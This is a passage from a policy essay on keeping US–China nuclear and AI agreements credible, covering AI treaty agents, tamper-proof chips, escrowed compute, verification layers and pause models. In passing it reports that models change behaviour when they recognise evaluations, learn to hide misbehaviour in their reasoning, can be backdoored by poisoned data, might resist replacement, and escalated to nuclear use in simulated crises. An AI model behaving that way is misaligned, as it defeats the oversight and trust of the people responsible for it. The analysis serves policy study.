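Ordinary AI agents could make treaties harder to keep. An agent that is loyal but ignores the law might break a treaty without orders because it expects its government to benefit, and the other side could not tell this from a deliberate violation. Agents are also less likely than human officials to refuse on moral grounds or talk to the press. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

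Both governments would have to trust the AI agents' legal judgement. Each side's agents might favour readings that suit their own government, and a state could flood the internet with slanted legal commentary to influence models trained on it. A tribunal could settle disputed meanings, and agents could be limited to records that both sides had authenticated. A government could still divide a banned operation among many agents, each of which might judge its own part lawful.

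Monitors could check compliance by comparing the weights of the model running in a data centre with those of the approved version. They could also send a random sample of its legal decisions to another AI system for review, or measure electricity use to detect computation that doesn't appear in the model's written reasoning. These checks would not reveal an unrestricted agent in a hidden data centre, or stop an officer from using ordinary software instead.

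It is also hard to know why a model reached a legal conclusion. *Mind The Gap* (2026) treats this as the technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that a model can reflect on legal questions and decide to refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge the problem. In tests by two legal scholars, models described the correct method for identifying international law but did not use it. Governments might still accept such a system if it kept reaching the right answers in difficult tests, much as people accept judges' rulings without being able to verify what the judges were thinking.

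Research on existing models makes that kind of testing less reassuring. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies in which models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it. Patell and Guest wrote in February 2026 that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests was still an unsolved technical problem. Developers can shape and inspect a model's behaviour well enough for most commercial uses, but a rival whose survival depended on the result would want much stronger evidence.

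A treaty could require agents that help with AI research to build only successors that also follow the treaty, but Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that the agents might need a dangerous amount of access and authority to do this. The parties could instead lock approved models against changes, but the locked models would soon be out of date, and both governments would be tempted to replace them.

### Chips that enforce the rules

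Governments could put the restriction in the hardware instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could report how the owner uses the chip or block computations that break agreed rules.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the chips accept new rules only if every approving state has signed them cryptographically, so no state could rewrite the rules alone. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, but a majority of the approving states can extend it, so no state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Hardware therefore protects against changing intentions better than a public promise does, because a new president could not cancel the arrangement just by announcing it.

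Both sides would have to trust the design, the factories and the enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends open-source designs, partly because there may be no outside body that every state would trust to look deep into its AI programme. Inspectors would still have to examine chips for tampering and account for missing ones. Patell and Guest say the technology might take several years to develop.

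A more basic limit is that a chip cannot easily determine what a computation is for. Aarne and Petrie note that it would be hard for a chip to detect even that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried parcels or bombs. It might detect almost no difference between software that counts missile trucks for a treaty and software that finds them for an attack. Hardware is better suited to limiting how much computing power a developer uses than to protecting a rival's missiles.

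The worst outcome would be a flaw that only one state knew about. That state could secretly free its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change to those rules, leaving every other state bound by them. The leader in AI would probably find such a flaw first.

Aarne and Petrie think that chips that only report violations may support a more stable agreement than chips that block them. Suppose the present balance is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state with a 75% chance of winning if it cheats first can expect 1.125, so it will cheat unless the race carries more than an 11% risk of catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie get about 10% in a similar calculation.) If secret preparation raised its chance of winning to 90%, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 26% to deter it. With chips that only report, the other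 side could start racing as soon as it saw the violation, so the first to cheat would gain less. Blocking would be safer only if a violation could bring a decisive advantage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie consider implausible at present.

A state could escape the system by making new chips without the enclosure. It would have to do this gradually, and no country currently has its own complete supply chain for advanced chips, so its rivals would probably have time to react.

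Engineers could also build restrictions into weapons. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which would fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal to reassure anyone, and both sides would have a motive to fool the sensors. A simpler restriction would disable a missile that entered a rival's airspace, but on a nuclear missile it would prevent retaliation as well as a first strike.

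### Assets held in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. The side leading in AI would hand over the assets at the start, so an escrow avoids the weakness of Reagan's offer to share missile defences, which relied on a later president to honour it.

Deciding when the leader should get its deposit back is hard. If the date is fixed, an aggressive leader can wait until the deposit is returned and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips in another country, where the leader could use them remotely for as long as they stayed there. If the leader attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the leader could recover its deposit only some years after its AI had reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

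The leader would have to trust the host not to seize the chips on a false accusation or steal the models running on them. The laggard would have to trust the host to act against a much stronger country, and to act before the leader could take the chips back by force. Inspectors from the laggard could check the chips fairly easily by visiting the site and counting them.

A bigger problem is that the deposit would shrink relative to the leader's economy. If the leader deposited assets worth 5% of its annual output and its economy then grew by 30% a year, after ten years the deposit would be worth less than 0.4% of its output. The old chips abroad would also matter less once the leader had newer ones at home. The leader would have to keep adding to the deposit as it built better systems, and it would have less reason to do so each year.

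### Automatic penalties and false alarms

Patell and Guest's most drastic device would lock or destroy some of the leader's key assets if sensors detected a first strike by the leader. For example, a switch could cut power to its military data centres. The leader would not have to fear a foreign host, but both sides would have to trust the sensors and the switch. They could design the system together and test copies of it, but nobody could test how it would respond to a real nuclear attack.

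The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Diplomats had time to argue about the evidence before sanctions returned, but a penalty meant to stop a disarming strike would have to take effect within minutes.

At that speed, a false alarm could be disastrous. If the yearly chance of a real first strike is one in 1,000 and the yearly chance of a false trigger is one in 100, about ten out of eleven triggers will be false. If both countries installed such a system, the chance of at least one false trigger within ten years would be about 18%. A country whose military computers suddenly shut down might think it was under attack, and if those computers helped run its early-warning network, it could not easily check whether it was.

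A rival could also fake evidence of an American strike to disable American systems just before its own attack. Officials could be given the power to cancel the penalty after a false alarm, but an aggressive government would use that power too. A short, partial shutdown would do less harm after a mistake but would also deter less. The more severe the penalty, the more certain the leading side will want to be that nobody can fake the trigger.

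The leader could also avoid the penalty by building new data centres without the switch. The parties could make such construction a trigger too, but that would create another way for the system to go off by mistake.

### A scenario in which rivals hand enforcement to AI

Vaynman's proposal that rivals build monitoring tools together could extend to enforcement. The two sides would jointly build an AI system and give it the power to prevent violations. So far this idea appears only in scenarios about the future, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed it.

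Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres and, in the mid-2030s, pause AI development at about the level of the most gifted people. They use these systems to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, once they are very certain of the result, they give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy, but the AI would refuse a leader's order to launch missiles for no reason. A reader's LessWrong comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another scenario published by the AI Futures Project, describes a system called Consensus-1 enforcing a treaty with a robotic police force.

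Such a system would deal with both of Patell and Guest's problems, because neither a stronger government nor a more aggressive one could overrule it. But it would have to allow retaliation as reliably as it blocked a first strike. A side that doubted this would doubt its own deterrent. A single hidden fault could disable both arsenals or leave one side unprotected.

Building the system jointly would let each side look for loopholes the other had left, though it might not find them. One side could try to slip corrupted examples into the training data, a method that Maas and Olasunkanmi say has worked regardless of the dataset's size. The two governments would also have to agree on every replacement for the system and know that the existing system would not resist being replaced. Plan A assumes that researchers will have solved these problems before the handover.

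### Certainty and doubt

Patell and Guest conclude that a US promise of restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Several measures together might be enough, but only with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of political effort. They think real rivals will be much less certain. China may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that an American government would use it to destroy other states. China may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

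Under these conditions, even imperfect measures can prevent a war. In the earlier example, the laggard would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of domination. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the leader would gain it if so, and a 70% chance that the leader would then use it. The total risk is about 25%, so the laggard attacks. If public commitments, restrictions on AI models and a deposit of chips abroad reduced the chance of use to 50%, the total risk would fall to 18% and the laggard would wait. If the laggard were certain that the leader would gain the advantage, the same measures would have to reduce the chance of use from 70% to 20%.

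## Whether a treaty would have to limit AI itself

Public promises, deposits and automatic penalties would all let the leader keep improving its AI. A treaty could instead limit the AI directly. That would address the source of the laggard's fears, but the leader would have to give up more, and inspectors would find the limit harder to check than a limit on missiles.

### Three designs

A treaty could limit nuclear weapons alone, add rules on particular military uses of AI, or restrict AI development. Restricting development usually means restricting training runs, in which developers use large numbers of chips for weeks or months to produce a new model.

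| Design | Example | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limits only | A cap on warheads and launchers | Every use of AI, including software that finds missile trucks |
| Nuclear limits plus rules on military uses of AI | Humans make every launch decision, and neither side hacks the other's nuclear command network | General progress in AI |
| Limits on AI development | A cap on the computing used in one training run | Existing models, and military software that needs little computing |

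The earlier formula for retaliation shows how much could depend on what a treaty limits. With the invented values used earlier for a large American lead, about 52 of China's 620 warheads would land, and capping China's warheads would not raise that number. If the United States also kept a promise not to interfere with China's command network, and the share of surviving warheads that receive a launch order rose back from 70% to 90%, about 67 would land. If limits on AI development had kept every share in the formula at its starting value, about 201 would land.

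The last figure is generous, because radar satellites and interceptors can improve without better AI, and the United States could still use the models it already had. Most proposals to limit AI development also have aims other than protecting missile trucks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training, track AI chips and ban some research. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and any protection for the trucks would be a side effect.

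### Human control of launch decisions

The rule with the most political support is that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed it in November 2024, and Donald Trump and Xi have since agreed on a similar principle for military decisions in general. Kimball wants to make the rule on nuclear weapons binding.

A treaty would have to define human control. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that US early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to organise incoming data, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). A president could personally give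 the launch order while relying on information that software had put together.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues got similar results with twelve later models. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

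Inspectors could not easily confirm that every launch order needs a human decision, because they would have to examine the command network, which is among the last things a nuclear power would show a rival. But a rule requiring a human decision may not need much checking, since most governments would gain little by secretly handing launch decisions to a machine. The exception is a state behind in AI that fears an attack on its leadership and might want something like the Soviet Perimeter system. That state would probably find the rule easier to accept if the state ahead in AI promised not to attack the weaker side's command network.

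Human control of nuclear weapons benefits both sides by reducing the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't protect missile trucks or submarines from being tracked. A ban on tracking them would help the side that is behind in AI more, but it would be much harder to check because the same software can count trucks in a garrison and look for them on patrol.

### Why military AI is hard to single out

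States find it harder to limit a technology when its military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors have to get close to tell them apart. If armed forces and businesses also use the technology for many purposes, close inspections reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military versions are easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could check the first limits | Warships and combat aircraft: states agreed on limits with no inspections or restricted ones |
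| Military versions are hard to recognise | Nuclear materials: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed SALT I.

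Limits on anti-satellite weapons were hard to separate from other space technology. In talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to prove it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

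Military AI has both problems. A model that plans deliveries and one that plans air strikes may run on the same chips and share most of their code, and AI is spreading through the armed forces and the economy. Past talks suggest that limits on military AI would be hard to negotiate, but they don't prove that limits are impossible. Only a few technologies have had both problems, and some of those talks failed partly for other reasons.

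These problems favour Péczeli's approach of restricting dangerous uses of AI, because a ban on hacking nuclear command networks, for example, needs no inspection of anyone's software. But the victim may learn of a violation only when it happens, which is too late if it is part of a disarming strike.

Large training runs are easier to detect than finished software because they need thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg's objection that AI cannot be counted and capped therefore applies less to the hardware used to train it.

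### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The declared training runs really produced the declared models.
- Those models meet the treaty's rules, for example by passing a safety test.
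- The declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres.
- Nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

They propose six layers of verification, each of which could provide largely separate evidence on all four points.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Both sides would have to trust the chips' suppliers |
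| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers repeat part of the declared work, and inspectors check that the total fits the power used | A cheater might design fake work that passes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
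| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Roughly, the accounting would compare the work a data centre's chips could do with the work its operator can explain. A data centre with 100,000 chips can do 9 million chip-days of work in 90 days. If its operator can explain only 8.5 million, the unexplained 500,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 50 days. But if the sensors could be wrong by 3%, the operator could hide 270,000 chip-days, enough to run 10,000 chips for 27 days.

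Several weak layers could be strong together. If each of the six had a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88%. With only the three layers that rely on people, it would be 66%. Those three could also fail together if a government staffed a secret project entirely with people it trusted.

States could start using the human layers fairly quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The tools are still not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert. David thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to check compliance. In July, leading figures at the major AI developers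 asked the US government to support work on better tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

Even perfect tools of this kind would miss some threats to a nuclear force. A program that recognises missile trucks in radar images may need far fewer than thousands of chips. A military laboratory could also adapt an existing model using its own classified images. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming a state has followed a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose.

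### Lessons from nuclear verification

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that people working on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Arms-control verification checks whether rivals are keeping an agreement with each other, and its form depends on what they agreed. A US-Chinese limit on AI would need arms-control verification, even if its inspectors borrowed IAEA methods, because both countries would legally keep military AI and each would want to check the other.

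Panda also thinks politics has been a bigger obstacle to verification than technology. When governments know little about a dangerous rival, they tend to plan for the worst case, as American planners did with a Soviet first strike. Good verification can narrow the range of possibilities, but no amount of it will satisfy a government that insists on ruling out every worst case.

Defining the limit would also be difficult. If a treaty capped the computing used in one training run, a developer could split a large run into several smaller ones and combine the results. Better training methods would also weaken the cap. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing when the treaty was signed.

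Panda therefore recommends doing the technical work before a political opening appears. A nuclear precedent suggests this can help. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's test sites and measured one underground explosion at each. A treaty limiting the size of such tests, which the two governments had signed in 1974, entered into force in 1990.

### How long a pause could last

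In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which a leader and a laggard both pause AI development but continue safety research. Gan asks whether either side would gain by secretly resuming development, and whether the monitoring needed to prevent this would cost more than the agreement is worth.

In the main example, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's expected results are then:

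| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A breakout pays better than keeping the agreement, so the agreement needs monitoring. The condition for deterrence follows in five steps:

1. If a country discovers a breakout in time, it will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0.
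2. Let *q* be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating is worth 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*), which is no better than complying if *q* is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
3. If monitoring would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of discovery within a response window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is about 0.383, so *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*.
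4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.
5. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The laggard starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A breakout that starts later therefore moves faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

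| Months into the pause | Time the laggard needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer worth keeping. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. After that, the roughly four months left in the planned 36-month pause would be too short for the laggard to catch up, so the leader would restart first. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A two-month delay between discovering a breakout and responding would end the agreement at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

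All these dates depend on invented values, and Gan says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The useful result is that the response window can shrink while the gap looks the same. Capping the number of chips would slow or stop the shrinking, but both countries would have to give up commercial computing as well.

Deterrence in this model also leaves a high chance that cheating would succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68% chance of going undetected until it is too late. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, that chance would still be 51% at the start of the pause. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably want a much better chance of detecting a breakout in time.

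The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the harm transparency can do to security. Suppose inspections also reveal military secrets worth 0.4 to the inspected country. Only 1.1 of the gain would be left to pay for monitoring, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 9.4 months, and the agreement would end at about month nine. If the secrets were worth more than about 0.64, the agreement could not start. The laggard may well lose more than that if inspectors learn how to find its missiles.

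An agreement is harder to maintain between rivals that are nearly equal. If the lagging side had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the main example's monitoring cost. With half the leader's computing power and no copying, it would have to be at least 7.3 months behind for an agreement to start. CAISI estimates that China is about eight months behind, only slightly more than that minimum.

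But a state that catches up in AI may still be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the laggard overtakes it. If the laggard then needed another year to build satellites and interceptors, the response window two years into the pause would be almost 18 months instead of 5.7. Hard-to-destroy nuclear forces could therefore make an AI agreement last longer. They would provide less extra time against a breakout in hacking or missile-tracking software, which a state could use almost at once.

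### Plan A, the pacing plan and the Manchester Compact

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is the most ambitious current proposal. Under it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and their pause would run from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and researchers would publish all their AI work.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Open research could make monitoring cheaper and breakouts easier to notice. But the plan also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best models, and rivals that are closer in capability have less time to respond to a breakout. The plan's success would depend on whether monitoring improved faster than the time to respond shrank.

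Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes American legislation instead of a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. One such wait is short compared with the 12 months a stopped leader has in Gan's example, but repeated waits would gradually reduce the lead.

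Gan also simulates a rule that makes developers use older models for AI research, which resembles Amodei's wait. If nobody else is racing, the rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. If an unrestricted laggard is also racing, the rule raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down just when AI is most dangerous, which lets the laggard draw closer. The scenario is extreme, but it shows why a domestic rule may need a matching foreign one. The podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is the more urgent task.

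Britain's proposal is closer to the rule on launch decisions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States, China and Russia belong to the G20 and could accept these principles without slowing their AI development. For the same reason, the compact would do little for a state that fears for its missiles, unless its independent checks covered military AI.

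### If one side could gain a lasting monopoly

Cold War treaties rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a race for AI may offer no similar basis for restraint. If the winner could keep a decisive advantage permanently, the leader would lose by slowing down or letting its rival monitor its work, however good the inspections were.

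Nuclear history gives this objection some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

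Daley replies that the leader may not know whether its lead will last. The two countries could then agree on something less demanding than a cap, such as declaring large training runs in advance and letting a joint body check the records. Both could keep training models, but each would have less reason to fear a surprise or pay for an emergency programme. For example, if the leader would gain 1 from this warning when its lead is temporary and lose 4 when the lead would have been permanent, it should accept if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is below 20% and refuse if it thinks the chance is higher.

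Plan A would make countries vulnerable to one another in a new way, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". But the United States, Russia and China are already vulnerable to one another's nuclear weapons, and an AI monopoly would not end that unless it also enabled its holder to defeat the others' retaliatory forces. While those forces can survive, even a confident leader has reason to fear a rival that feels cornered. A nuclear treaty that helped the lagging country keep its ability to retaliate would therefore also preserve one of the leader's reasons to accept limits on AI.
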